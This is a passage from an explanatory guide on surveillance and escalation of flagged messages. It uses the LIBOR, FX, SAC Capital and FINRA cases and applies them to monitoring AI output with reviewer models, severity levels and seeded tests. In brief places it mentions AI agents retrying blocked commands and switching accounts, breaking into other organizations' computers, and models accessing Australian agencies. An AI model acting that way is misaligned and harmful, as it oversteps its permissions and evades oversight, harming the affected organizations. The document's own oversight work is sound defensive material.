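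Reducing the number of alerts may not be enough to fix poor review. TradeStation, an online brokerage, switched to a surveillance system that produced about 50 trading alerts a day, and later added three analysts. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities* reports that from 2016 to 2022, before and after the switch, TradeStation's analysts frequently closed alerts with no further action. J.P. Morgan Securities, which settled with FINRA, failed to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about one representative's customers.

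**Grouping alerts.** A supervisor who saw all 130 Great Point emails together, under the representative's name, would have found it much harder to pass them as harmless. An AI company can group alerts by user, task, model version or similar wording. If 10,000 alerts fall into 500 groups and people read five from each, they read 2,500 alerts, which takes about ten full-time reviewers instead of 42. This works only if the alerts within each group are truly alike, because one dangerous answer could go unread among 19 harmless ones.

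**Second readers.** If two people each miss 30% of violations and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. In practice, the same disguised wording may fool both, and each may rely on the other to be careful. The experiments are inconclusive, as Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which a second searcher did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the two people in the latter study as working together on the same search.

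Second readers should probably work without seeing the first decision. They also double the reading, so a firm may want to reserve them for serious risks and a random selection of closed alerts. FINRA's 2007 guidance similarly advises firms to consider having their legal or compliance department read emails again after problems at a branch, and to include some emails in routine branch inspections.

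Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the effect of rarity by asking people which object most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. Someone still has to decide whether that object is a real target, and when other researchers added this decision as a second step, the effect returned. A firm could have one person pick out the most suspicious sentence in each message and another judge only those sentences, with their context. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on text.

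If wandering attention causes many of the misses, shorter shifts and rotating between tasks should help. Dewis and colleagues did not vary shift length or task, so the evidence for this is indirect. A reviewer who changes desks every week may also never learn how a particular team normally writes. Rotating reviewers between reading alerts and investigating escalated cases within the same business would partly avoid this problem.

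Quotas on the number of alerts reviewed reward reviewers for skipping investigations, which is a reason to set quotas on time instead. Suppose 95% of alerts take one minute and 5% need 20 minutes of investigation. The average is just under two minutes, so a manager might set a quota of 240 alerts per eight-hour day. A reviewer who investigates properly will need almost the whole day to meet it, while one who spends a minute on every alert will finish in four hours by skipping the investigations most likely to reveal a violation.

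Rewards can affect what people find. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. A volume quota gives reviewers the same credit for properly investigating a violation as for closing a disclaimer in five seconds. But a bonus for each escalation would let them earn more by reporting harmless messages.

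Under a time quota, reviewers spend a set number of hours reading but don't have to get through a set number of alerts. If the backlog grows, the manager has to hire more people, improve the flagging rules, or decide which alerts to leave unread and record why.

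## Escalating a problem and acting on it

Once a reviewer recognizes a false guarantee, they have to report it to someone with the authority to act, early enough for that person to do so. In its 2007 guidance, FINRA tells any firm that delegates reviews to have a protocol for passing regulatory problems to the designated supervisor or another suitable department. FINRA lets the firm set the levels of escalation and the internal deadlines.

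### From the first reviewer to the regulator

The table shows one way the broker's email to the retired customer could be handled. The time limits are invented, except for the 30 days in the last row.

| Who | What triggers the step | What they do | What they record | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | The software flags the email | Reads the exchange, then closes or escalates the alert | The decision and the words it rests on | One business day |
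| Specialist investigator | The reviewer suspects a violation, or alerts about one broker pile up | Searches the broker's other emails, checks the trades and calls the customer | The evidence, the broker's explanation and how the investigator checked it | Two weeks |
| Supervisor who can stop the conduct | The investigator finds a probable violation, or customers could lose money in the meantime | Restricts, suspends or dismisses the broker and compensates the customer | The action and the reasons, including reasons for doing nothing | The same day if customers are still at risk |
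| Regulator | The firm dismisses the broker, or learns of something else it must report | Decides whether to investigate | The firm keeps its report and the date it learned the facts | 30 days after a dismissal |

The supervisor doesn't have to wait for the investigation to finish before acting. If the broker is still writing to customers, the firm can require approval of every outgoing message until it knows more.

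An investigation can also start without an alert. FINRA advises firms to consider a concentrated review of an employee's email when a regulatory examination, an internal audit or a customer complaint raises a concern.

The first reviewer closes most alerts, so someone has to check those decisions, which nobody did at Great Point. A supervisor could read a random sample of closed alerts, as well as every closed alert about a person who keeps generating alerts.

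Delay at the last step can harm people outside the firm. A US brokerage must notify FINRA within 30 days of a representative's departure, and must amend the notice within 30 days of learning that it is wrong or incomplete. In 2019 FINRA fined J.P. Morgan Securities $1.1 million for failing to disclose 89 internal reviews or allegations of misconduct on time over six years. FINRA found that the delays prevented many investigations and kept other firms and the public from learning about the allegations, some of which concerned misappropriated funds.

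### Ten thousand alerts about one broker's customers

J.P. Morgan Securities had a more expensive failure between January 2016 and April 2020. Its software raised thousands of alerts about the accounts of one representative's customers, and FINRA found that the firm did not reasonably act on them. The firm had to investigate and escalate these alerts in much the same way as alerts about messages.

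The representative had customers borrow money to buy large positions in high-yield securities, such as risky bonds and preferred stock. ThinkAdvisor (2026) quotes FINRA's explanation that the strategy relied on the securities earning more interest than the loans cost. Borrowing magnifies losses. A customer who puts in $100,000 and borrows another $100,000 loses half of their own money if prices fall by 25%. The lender may then demand more cash (a margin call) and force the customer to sell while prices are low. The representative recommended the strategy to some seniors and to people who had never borrowed to invest.

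GRC Report's *JPMorgan Securities Hit With $3.25 Million FINRA Fine Over Supervision Lapses* puts the total at nearly 10,000 alerts, or about 190 a month and nine every working day. More than 2,500 of them were about accounts that held too much of one kind of investment. The firm closed many of the nearly 10,000 alerts without a substantive review or with generic responses that ignored the details of the account.

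The firm often failed to contact customers whose account activity didn't fit their profile, although its procedures called for this. It also suppressed margin call notices and changed some customers' recorded risk tolerance from moderate to aggressive without first checking with them. If software compares an account with the recorded risk tolerance, such a change can stop the alerts without making the account safer. FINRA doesn't claim that the firm changed the records to stop alerts.

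The customers were also supposed to approve each trade in advance. Instead, the representative traded based on recommendations made weekly, monthly or quarterly. When people inside the firm raised concerns about this, the firm largely accepted the representative's assurances that the customers had agreed. The firm could have tested those assurances by calling a few customers.

Markets fell in March 2020, and many customers had to sell at steep losses. By the end of April they had begun to file complaints and arbitration claims. The firm reviewed the representative's trading and limited the borrowing only after that. It dismissed the representative in 2021. It has since paid over $55 million to customers who complained and offered about $1.35 million to six others. In April 2026 it accepted a censure and a $3.25 million fine in a FINRA case that began with a customer's arbitration claim.

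Earlier action might have saved some of the $55 million, but nobody can tell how much, since the market would have fallen anyway. Better detection would have done little for these customers, because the firm already had about 10,000 warnings.

### Why a profitable employee is hard to stop

FINRA's summary doesn't include how much the representative earned for the firm, so revenue may not explain the inaction. But there is an obvious danger that revenue will discourage managers from acting. Suppose a broker brings in $2 million a year, the branch manager gets 2% of that as a bonus, and there is a 5% chance each year that the broker's methods will cost the firm $55 million.

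- Expected cost to the firm = 5% × $55 million = $2.75 million a year
- Revenue the firm gives up by stopping the broker = $2 million a year
- Bonus the manager gives up by stopping the broker = $40,000 a year

The firm should stop the broker, but the manager would certainly lose $40,000 by doing so and would not have to pay the $55 million. The manager might be fired over a scandal, but may have left by then. If the manager intervenes, everyone will notice the missing revenue but not the loss that intervening prevented.

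Besides giving the decision to someone outside the branch, a firm can hold back part of the manager's bonus for several years and cancel it if serious misconduct comes to light.

### Joining weak alerts

Ten weak alerts about one person can be stronger evidence than one alarming email. To see why, start with the odds that a broker is dishonest before any alert arrives. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how much more likely it is to come from a dishonest broker than from an honest one:

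new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if dishonest / chance if honest).

Suppose one broker in 1,000 is dishonest, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. A strong alert multiplies the odds by 50 and a weak one by 2.

| Alerts about one broker | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the broker is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| One weak alert | 2 | 0.2% |
| One strong alert | 50 | 4.8% |
| Ten weak alerts with unrelated causes | 1,024 | 51% |
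| Ten weak alerts with the same cause | 2 | 0.2% |

Each of the weak alerts, taken alone, is probably harmless. Ten different reviewers could each reasonably close one alert about the same broker, and the firm would miss that the broker is as likely as not to be dishonest.

The last row shows why counting alerts is not enough. If all ten alerts come from the word "guarantee" in the same email signature, they should count as no more than one. Alerts that someone has investigated and found harmless should also count for little. But at J.P. Morgan Securities, many alerts were closed without a proper review, so their closure was not evidence that they were harmless.

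Busy brokers also generate more alerts. If a broker's volume of business normally produces two harmless alerts a month, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 20,000, assuming the alerts are independent. For a broker who normally gets eight, ten or more would occur in 28% of months. A firm should therefore compare each person's alerts with the number expected for that amount of business.

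The length of the alert history also matters. A broker who triggers one weak alert a month for ten months will never stand out in a system that shows reviewers only the last 30 days.

Grouping by person can hide a pattern. J.P. Morgan Securities paid a total of $2.18 million after at least 15 representatives recommended short-term trades in newly issued preferred stock, often at a loss to customers. GRC Report's *JP Morgan Securities Hit with $2.18 Million Penalty Over Preferred Stock Flipping* reports that the firm's surveillance tools focused on individual accounts and missed risks tied to the product. Each representative's trades might have looked normal, so the firm also needed to group alerts by product.

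An AI agent that opens an unrelated file, retries a blocked command and then switches to another account may have an innocent reason for each step, so a reviewer should see all three together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) similarly supports looking at users' conversations as a whole, because a harmless-looking message can be part of a more worrying pattern.

### Severity levels for AI output

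A company that reviews AI output can decide in advance how it should respond to each kind of failure. The levels and times below are suggestions. If the law sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, the company has to meet it.

| Level | Example | Who can act alone | First action | Who else hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | The reviewer | Correct the source within a week | The product team |
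| 2. Moderate | A bank's chatbot quotes an outdated fee | The person responsible for reviews | Block the answer and search for similar ones within a day | Customers who received it |
| 3. Serious | A medical chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose | The safety officer on duty | Switch off the feature within an hour | Affected users, the model's supplier and any regulator concerned |
| 4. Critical | An agent breaks into another organization's computers | The safety officer on duty | Stop the agent and withdraw the model from similar work immediately | The victims, the authorities and other companies at risk |

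The level should depend on how bad the harm could be, how many people it could reach and whether it is still going on. It shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer is certain. Suppose switching off the medical feature costs $5,000 an hour, while leaving a dangerous fault running would do $200,000 of harm an hour. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above

5,000 / 200,000 = 2.5%.

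An officer who waits for proof of a problem would act far too late, so the officer needs the power to turn the feature off without asking the head of the product, and protection from blame if the alarm turns out to be false. Turning the feature back on is less urgent, so the company can require a test and a second person's approval first.

Withdrawing a whole model can also hurt people who depend on it, so it makes sense to remove only the smallest part that certainly contains the fault, such as one tool or one type of answer. If nobody can tell where the fault is, the company may have to go back to an earlier version, after checking that the earlier version doesn't have the same problem.

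### When one bad output should start a search

A broker's false guarantee may be a single careless mistake, but a chatbot's error is more likely to recur because the same model answers everyone. When reviewers find one output at level 2 or above, they should therefore normally search for others.

How someone found the error also matters. If the company reviews a random one in 500 answers and finds one that gives a dangerous dose, that suggests, very roughly, 500 such answers in all. If a user's complaint revealed the error, the company can't estimate the total this way, and it can't assume that the case was unique.

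The team can start by asking the chatbot the same question 100 times, in different words, to see how often the error returns. It can then search the log for similar questions and for the wrong dose, going back at least to the last change in the model, its instructions or its source documents. A reviewer model can sort the results so that people can read the most likely errors first. If the cause is an outdated document, the team should also check every other product that uses it.

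Telling the people affected may take much longer than finding the fault. In September 2026 OpenAI apologized to Australia and publicly named four agencies that its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. An organization whose systems an agent has entered needs to know within hours, even if the AI company can't yet explain what happened, because it may have to change passwords and look for damage.

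### The account that OpenAI banned

The best-known dispute about escalation at an AI company concerns a user's conversations with ChatGPT. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at a local school.

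OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026), writing that human reviewers had considered a referral but had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting banned users missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had not stopped the conduct or led anyone else to look into it.

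Who made the decision is in dispute. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports on 30 complaints from people who were at the school, who allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says the investigators report to him. If the allegation is true, the case closely parallels that of a branch manager protecting a profitable broker. A record made at the time, showing the investigators' recommendation, the final decision and who made it, should help settle the question.

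OpenAI has since described an escalation process with more steps. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and send more serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and the user no longer has to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the 2025 account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

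Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its criteria "several months ago". The attack came only 16 days before the letter, which suggests that the update came before the attack. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the update did come first, OpenAI might have caught the attacker's account in time by rereading the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. A company that changes its criteria should reopen its most serious closed cases.

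Minister Solomon asked for such a review in March. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confirmed it was under way, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). This policy combines alerts over time and gives the company an option between doing nothing and calling the police.

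### The case against a low threshold for reporting

Most users who write about violence are writing fiction, discussing the news or venting anger, so reporting all of them after such an attack would mostly flag people who aren't planning one. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack and mention it.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attackers reported | 50 | 90 |
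| Harmless users reported | 500 (one in a million) | 50,000 (one in 10,000) |

The loose threshold finds 40 more attackers and reports 49,500 more harmless people, or about 1,240 for each extra attacker. The police could visit any of those harmless people because of a private conversation. The police might also treat 50,000 reports the way J.P. Morgan Securities treated its 10,000 alerts, and would then miss many of the extra attackers.

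Privacy also has practical value, because people who fear being reported may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it then can't direct them to help. When OpenAI first described its reporting policy, in a post about users in distress, it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Futurism also raised the danger of swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home.

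These are strong reasons against a low threshold for calling the police, but weaker reasons against a low threshold for further review. A specialist who reads more of a flagged user's conversations also intrudes on privacy, though far less than a police visit does. In the example, a company could send all 50,090 cases flagged under the loose threshold to specialists and refer to the police only those that still seem dangerous after they investigate. The specialists would need the time and independence to disagree with the first reviewer.

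British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold at which every AI company must report planned violence, with penalties for failing to. A common rule would keep each company from setting the threshold to suit its own reputation. Whoever writes the rule would need to know how well the present thresholds work, which the published figures don't show. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027. To be useful for setting a threshold, the report would have to include how many accounts reviewers flagged, how many of those the investigators examined, and how many referrals the police found justified.

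## Finding out what the review misses

A firm can fix a weak stage of its review only if it knows that the stage is missing violations. Several banks and a large hedge fund learned of their missed violations from regulators and prosecutors, who found years of misconduct described in the firms' own emails and chats.

### Requests for a different interest rate

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark that determined payments on loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a price or rate). Each day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. For US dollars, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest of 16 submissions and averaged the other eight. Traders at the same banks made or lost money when LIBOR moved, so the employees who submitted the rates had to ignore the traders' interests.

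At Barclays, traders simply asked for the rate they wanted. The *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator renamed the FCA in 2013, lists at least 257 requests between January 2005 and June 2009 about dollar LIBOR, yen LIBOR and EURIBOR, a similar euro benchmark. In February 2006, traders asked about dollar LIBOR on 16 of the 20 days when the bank submitted it. One trader promised to write a submitter's name in golden letters in a future book about the business, and the submitter replied, "I would prefer this [to] not be in any book!" Another trader set calendar reminders to ask.

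Tiny changes were worth a lot of money. One trader wrote that the desk had about $80 billion of contracts that depended on the three-month rate on a single day. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on that day it was worth

$80 billion × 0.0001 × 3/12 = $2 million.

If Barclays' submission was one of the eight in the average, moving it by one basis point moved LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point, which was worth $250,000 to the desk.

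Barclays kept many of these messages, but it had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009 and did not check for unusual ones until April 2010. Its compliance department heard about problems with the submissions three times in 2007 and 2008. In December 2007, when managers wanted lower figures to avoid bad press during the financial crisis, a submitter warned of "patently false rates". Compliance never spoke to the submitter, and told the FSA that the bank's own rates were within a reasonable range. In autumn 2008, compliance objected by email to another instruction to lower the rates. The compliance officer thought the email would "nip it in the bud", but a senior manager repeated the instruction three days later.

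Outsiders applied the pressure that Barclays' staff had not. In April 2008, *The Wall Street Journal* questioned LIBOR by comparing banks' submissions with other measures of their borrowing costs. The comparison didn't require reading anyone's email. The CFTC was investigating by that October, and Barclays paid the FSA £59.5 million in 2012.

UBS had the same problem on a larger scale. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) on UBS counts more than 800 written requests to the bank's own submitters about yen LIBOR, and more than 1,000 to brokers who could influence other banks. Traders often made requests in open chats and group emails that included at least 70 other employees. At least 45 people took part in or knew about the attempts, according to the FSA's *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings*. Compliance and five internal audits all missed the manipulation.

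Press coverage prompted UBS to review its process in 2008. It asked one submitter to analyze a period of their own work, and the analysis left out a trader's request that the submitter had received and rejected. UBS then introduced reports on any submission that differed by more than ten basis points from the bank's borrowing costs or the published rate. These reports never caught a manipulated submission. The ten-point limit was far too loose, since one Barclays submitter had adjusted rates by only one or two basis points and UBS routinely rounded its Swiss franc rates by half a basis point or less. In any case, all four managers responsible for the monitoring already knew about the manipulation.

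Deutsche Bank monitored its front-office staff's messages, but the monitoring used no LIBOR-specific terms, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The bank nevertheless assured the regulator that its LIBOR controls were adequate. The FCA found that the person who drafted this statement knew it was false.

### Currency traders in a chatroom

In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control their currency trading. Traders had tried to manipulate "the fix", a benchmark exchange rate calculated from trades in a 60-second window around 4 p.m. in London. A bank that has promised to sell euros to clients at the fix profits if it buys the euros for less than the fix.

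The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on JPMorgan describes trading on one afternoon. About 15 minutes before the fix, a JPMorgan trader and a trader at another bank told each other how many euros they had to buy for clients. The other trader wrote, "i'd prefer we join forces", and JPMorgan's trader answered, "lets double team em". Both then took on more buying than their clients' orders required. Together they made 41% of the euro purchases against the dollar during the window. The rate rose, and JPMorgan made about $33,000.

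JPMorgan monitored its London traders' chatrooms, but only for money laundering and wall-crossing (giving an outsider confidential information about a planned deal). That monitoring did not detect the manipulation, and the misconduct continued for years. In March 2012, trading staff asked compliance about sharing information with other banks before a fix. Compliance emailed sensible advice, but there is no record that anyone passed it on more widely or changed the bank's controls. The FCA identified the attempts at manipulation in its own investigation.

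By then, JPMorgan had read the FSA's notices about LIBOR. It reviewed similar benchmarks and tightened its rules for them, but left the two main currency fixes out of the review. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* on HSBC, that bank also improved its benchmark controls after the LIBOR cases but didn't fix the causes of misconduct in currency trading. Both banks seem to have looked for problems too similar to LIBOR, though the danger extended to any benchmark that traders could both influence and profit from.

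### The hedge fund that deleted its chats

SAC Capital was a hedge fund group that managed more than $15 billion at its peak. In 2013 a federal grand jury charged its management companies with insider trading between 1999 and at least 2010. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. S.A.C. Capital Advisors, L.P*, quotes an October 2007 email in which an analyst recommended a trade: "My edge is contacts at the company and their distribution channel."

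A portfolio manager forwarded the email to a chief operating officer in the group, saying that the line "may wake up some of our legal eagles". The officer replied that the line might prompt an inquiry, but took it to mean only that the analyst had good relationships with the company's management. Nobody interviewed the analyst. Prosecutors alleged that the recommendation was based on confidential information about the company's earnings.

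Until September 2008, SAC automatically deleted all chats after 36 hours and unsaved emails after 30 days. As early as 2005, its head of compliance had recommended searching messages for suspicious terms, but compliance staff rarely did so until late 2009. They also missed emails arranging calls between a portfolio manager and a doctor. Some of these emails openly stated that the doctor had confidential information about a drug trial. The two spoke roughly 42 times, and the fund gained or avoided losing about $276 million by trading before the results came out.

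SAC Capital's compliance department had identified one suspected case of insider trading in its entire history. The firm fined the two employees involved, kept them on, and did not report them. Federal prosecutors exposed the other cases, and the SAC companies pleaded guilty to all counts and agreed to pay $1.184 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAC Capital Management Companies Plead Guilty To Insider Trading Charges*.

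### Four reasons nobody acted

| Cause | Examples | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had no record | SAC deleted chats, and Barclays traders also made requests aloud | Trying to retrieve a test message months later |
| Nobody searched for it | JPMorgan monitored chats for other offenses, and Deutsche Bank had no LIBOR terms | Planting a test message for each serious risk |
| Someone raised it, but someone else let it drop | An SAC executive explained away an email, and Barclays' compliance department didn't follow up warnings | Having someone independent reexamine closed concerns |
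| Managers knew and allowed it | UBS put managers who knew about the manipulation in charge of monitoring | Comparing the bank's figures with outside data |

Better flagging would have helped mainly at JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank. At UBS, even a perfect filter would have achieved little if its alerts had gone to the four managers in charge of monitoring.

### What enforcement cases leave out

These cases are a biased sample, because a scheme that surveillance stops early rarely becomes a scandal. Suppose employees at many banks start 100 schemes, and surveillance catches 90 of them in the first week. The banks quietly dismiss those involved, and regulators later uncover the other ten. The public record then contains only the ten schemes that surveillance missed, even though its recall was 90%. So the LIBOR and currency cases show how surveillance can fail, but not how often it does.

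Readers today also know what to look for. In 2006 a Barclays trader wrote, "High 1m and high 3m if poss please". A reviewer who had never heard of LIBOR manipulation could easily have taken this for an ordinary order, though the submitter's wish to stay out of the book should have puzzled anyone.

Enforcement cases reveal even less about misconduct that monitoring deterred, though a few of the quoted messages give conflicting hints. In May 2009 a Barclays submitter refused a trader's request because "compliance would have a real issue with that". Two months later, a new portfolio manager at SAC told the fund's owner about a planned trade and apologized for being cryptic. The head of compliance had explained the rules the day before. Fear of compliance stopped the submitter from changing a rate, but it seems only to have made the portfolio manager more careful about what to write.

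A firm that wants to measure deterrence could introduce monitoring in its branches in random order and compare the monitored branches with those still waiting. It should use customer complaints and suspicious trades as measures, not alerts, because a branch without monitoring has no alerts. Even in a monitored branch, a fall in alerts could mean employees are behaving better or have learned to avoid the search terms.

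### Alerts that silently failed

Sometimes a firm chooses the right thing to search for, but the search doesn't work. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes faults that affected trading alerts at three unnamed firms. Message alerts can fail in the same ways.

One firm bought software that flagged possible insider dealing only if a large price move coincided with a news story. The news feed was switched off and nobody noticed, so the software could not produce an insider dealing alert for over three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade that the firm had not reported.

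Another firm wrote its own software to find people who bought or sold corporate bonds just before the price moved. Because of a coding mistake, the alert went off only if the firm also traded the bond on the day of the price move. This made little difference for bonds that trade every day. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday, its price jumped on Wednesday, and the firm didn't trade it that day, there was no alert. The fault lasted several years. The software was producing plenty of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, so the firm assumed it worked. The compliance team discovered the mistake only when it looked for an alert matching a concern that trading staff had reported.

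The remaining firm's surveillance system did not receive the orders that some clients sent directly to one trading venue, although the firm believed the system received all client orders. Again, the other orders generated alerts as usual, which may have reassured the firm.

Counting alerts could have revealed the missing news feed. If a working system would raise two alerts a month on average, the chance of none in three months is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. But counts would not have helped the other two firms, whose totals looked normal.

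The FCA also asked nine investment banks how they tested their alerts for front running, in which a trader who knows of a client's order trades ahead of it. Most tested them in some way every year, but about half concentrated on adjusting the alert's thresholds. Changing the thresholds would not have fixed any of the three faults. A bank that tests only thresholds assumes that the data and the code are right. The review covered only one type of alert, so other alerts may get better testing.

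### Planting messages with known violations

A seeded test is a message containing a known violation. The firm sends it through the ordinary mail system, without telling the reviewers, to see whether it gets caught. Adding it directly to the review queue would leave the capture stage untested.

Suppose a firm plants 60 messages. The archive receives 57 of them, the software flags 48, and reviewers escalate 36. The estimated recall of the whole process is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 71%. The firm also learns that it lost three messages at capture, nine at flagging and 12 at human review. Finding 60 real violations by random sampling instead could take years of reading.

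The weakness of this method is that someone has to invent the violations. Suppose half of a firm's real violations are obvious and half are disguised, and the review process catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the disguised ones. Its true recall is 60%. If 50 of the 60 planted messages are obvious, the process will catch about 48 of the 60, and the firm will think recall is 80%. The firm can reduce this error by adapting real past violations and by having someone who hasn't seen the word list write the rest. It should also report results for obvious and disguised messages separately.

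The messages must also cover unusual cases. The firm with the faulty bond alert would have passed a test that used a frequently traded bond. It needed a test in which a client bought a rarely traded bond, the price rose two days later, and the firm made no trade that day. The firm with the missing orders needed to send a test order by every route its clients used.

Planted messages can cause trouble. One that seems to come from a real broker could damage that broker's record, and an escalated one could end in a false report to the regulator. The firm can use invented employees as the senders, changing the names often so that reviewers don't learn to recognize them, and should never send a planted message to a real customer. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted messages, stop each test before it leads to real action, and label the messages afterward so that nobody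 mistakes them for evidence years later.

### Searching old messages again

TD and Raymond James each had to carry out a look-back review after FINRA found failures in their email review. A look-back review is expensive if the firm reads without a plan, so it makes sense to start where misconduct would have been most profitable. Many interest rate futures settled at the LIBOR published two days before the third Wednesday of March, June, September and December. A bank looking for manipulation could have begun with the messages its traders sent just before those settlements. Reviewers can then search for the names and phrases that appear in each suspicious message.

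After the LIBOR scandal, the FSA investigated whether its own staff had received signs of "lowballing", in which banks submitted rates that were too low. Its internal auditors reviewed 97,000 documents in detail and judged that 26 referred to lowballing or could have been read that way. At two minutes a document, the review would take about 3,230 hours, or 124 hours for each relevant document.

The two clearest signs about a specific bank were phone calls from Barclays to the FSA in March and April 2008. In the April call, a Barclays manager described the bank as "not clean clean, but clean in principle". The remark sounds more damning now than it probably did then, because the FSA's staff were dealing with a financial crisis and did not regulate LIBOR submissions.

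Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether the original reviewers were careless. A firm can test this by mixing the missed messages with ordinary ones from the same period and giving the whole set to reviewers who don't know the outcome. If four out of five reviewers escalate a message, the original reviewer probably should have too. If none do, the firm needs to change its instructions or give reviewers more context rather than blame the original reviewer.

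### Comparing the review with outside evidence

Two of the three faults in the FCA's newsletter were discovered because someone outside the surveillance team noticed suspicious trading that had triggered no alert. A firm can make this check routine. Whenever a complaint, lawsuit, news story or regulator's question leads to a confirmed violation, someone should check whether the review had already found it and, if not, which stage missed it.

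Such cases also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the review finds 60 violations in a year. Complaints lead the firm to 20 violations, including six that the review had already found. Then

estimated recall = 6 / 20 = 30%

estimated total violations = 60 / 0.30 = 200.

With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 12% to 54%. The estimate also assumes that the review is as likely to catch violations that lead to complaints as those that don't. It is probably too high, because blatant misconduct tends both to upset customers and to trigger alerts. Complaints also reveal little about insider trading, since the person on the other side of the trade rarely knows it happened.

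For offenses that produce no complaints, a firm can look at results, as the *Journal* did when it compared submissions with borrowing costs. The FSA later checked 111 requests about dollar LIBOR in Barclays' messages against what the bank submitted. The submission was consistent with the request about 70% of the time. Barclays had both sets of data and could have done the same analysis years earlier.

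### Re-running old cases after a change

A change that improves one part of a review system can break another. Software engineers guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. The FCA suggests that firms consider regression testing even when the change is to another system that supplies data to the surveillance system.

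The total score can hide new failures. Suppose a firm has 200 past violations on file, and its current system flags 180 of them while a new one flags 182. The new system may catch 14 that the current one misses, but miss 12 that the current one catches. If those 12 all involve insider trading, the firm should not switch. Someone should therefore read every violation that the current system catches and the new one misses.

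A firm can draw test cases from other firms' scandals. After the LIBOR notices came out, any bank could have run the quoted messages through its own software, then rewritten them to fit other benchmarks. This might have led JPMorgan to its currency chatrooms before the FCA found them.

Old test cases become less useful as people adapt. In autumn 2009 UBS took responsibility for submissions away from its traders, who then disguised their requests as "market colour", or general information about the market. A test made up only of the earlier, blunter requests would have missed this change. A firm therefore has to add new cases as it finds them. Raymond James did not periodically test its word list, so it had no way to notice that the list was becoming outdated.

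### A test plan for AI output

A company that reviews AI output can keep a fixed set of known bad outputs and test its reviewer model on them after every change. The outputs can come from past incidents, complaints, random samples, and staff who try to provoke failures. Each saved case should include the whole conversation, any documents the AI system used, and why people judged the output bad.

| What changed | What to do |
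|---|---|
| The reviewer model, its instructions or its threshold | Run it on all the saved outputs |
| The policy | Have people relabel the saved outputs under the new policy, then run the reviewer model on them |
| The AI system under review | Give the new version the saved questions, have people label its fresh answers, and run the reviewer model on those |
| The app, the log or a supplier's software | Plant bad outputs through every route to the log |
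| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Run a small test every week, in case a supplier has changed something without notice |

The easiest mistake is to change a chatbot and then test the unchanged reviewer model on the old chatbot's answers. The results will be about the same as last time, whatever the new chatbot is like. The new chatbot may make the same false promise as the old one, but in a style that the reviewer model handles badly, and only a test on the new chatbot's answers can show this.

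A better chatbot makes this test harder, because it gives fewer bad answers to test on. If 500 saved questions produce only 12 bad answers and the reviewer model flags 10 of them, its recall could be from about 52% to 98%. The company can ask each question many times to collect more bad answers. It could also instruct the chatbot to answer badly, but deliberate errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

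A reviewer model can also give different verdicts on the same text when run more than once. If it flags a bad answer 80% of the time, it will usually pass a single test. Running the case five times gives a 67% chance of seeing at least one miss (1 − 0.8^5).

The plan below is for an invented bank whose chatbot gives a million answers a month.

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 181 saved answers, such as false guarantees or another customer's account details | The reviewer model flags at least 177 |
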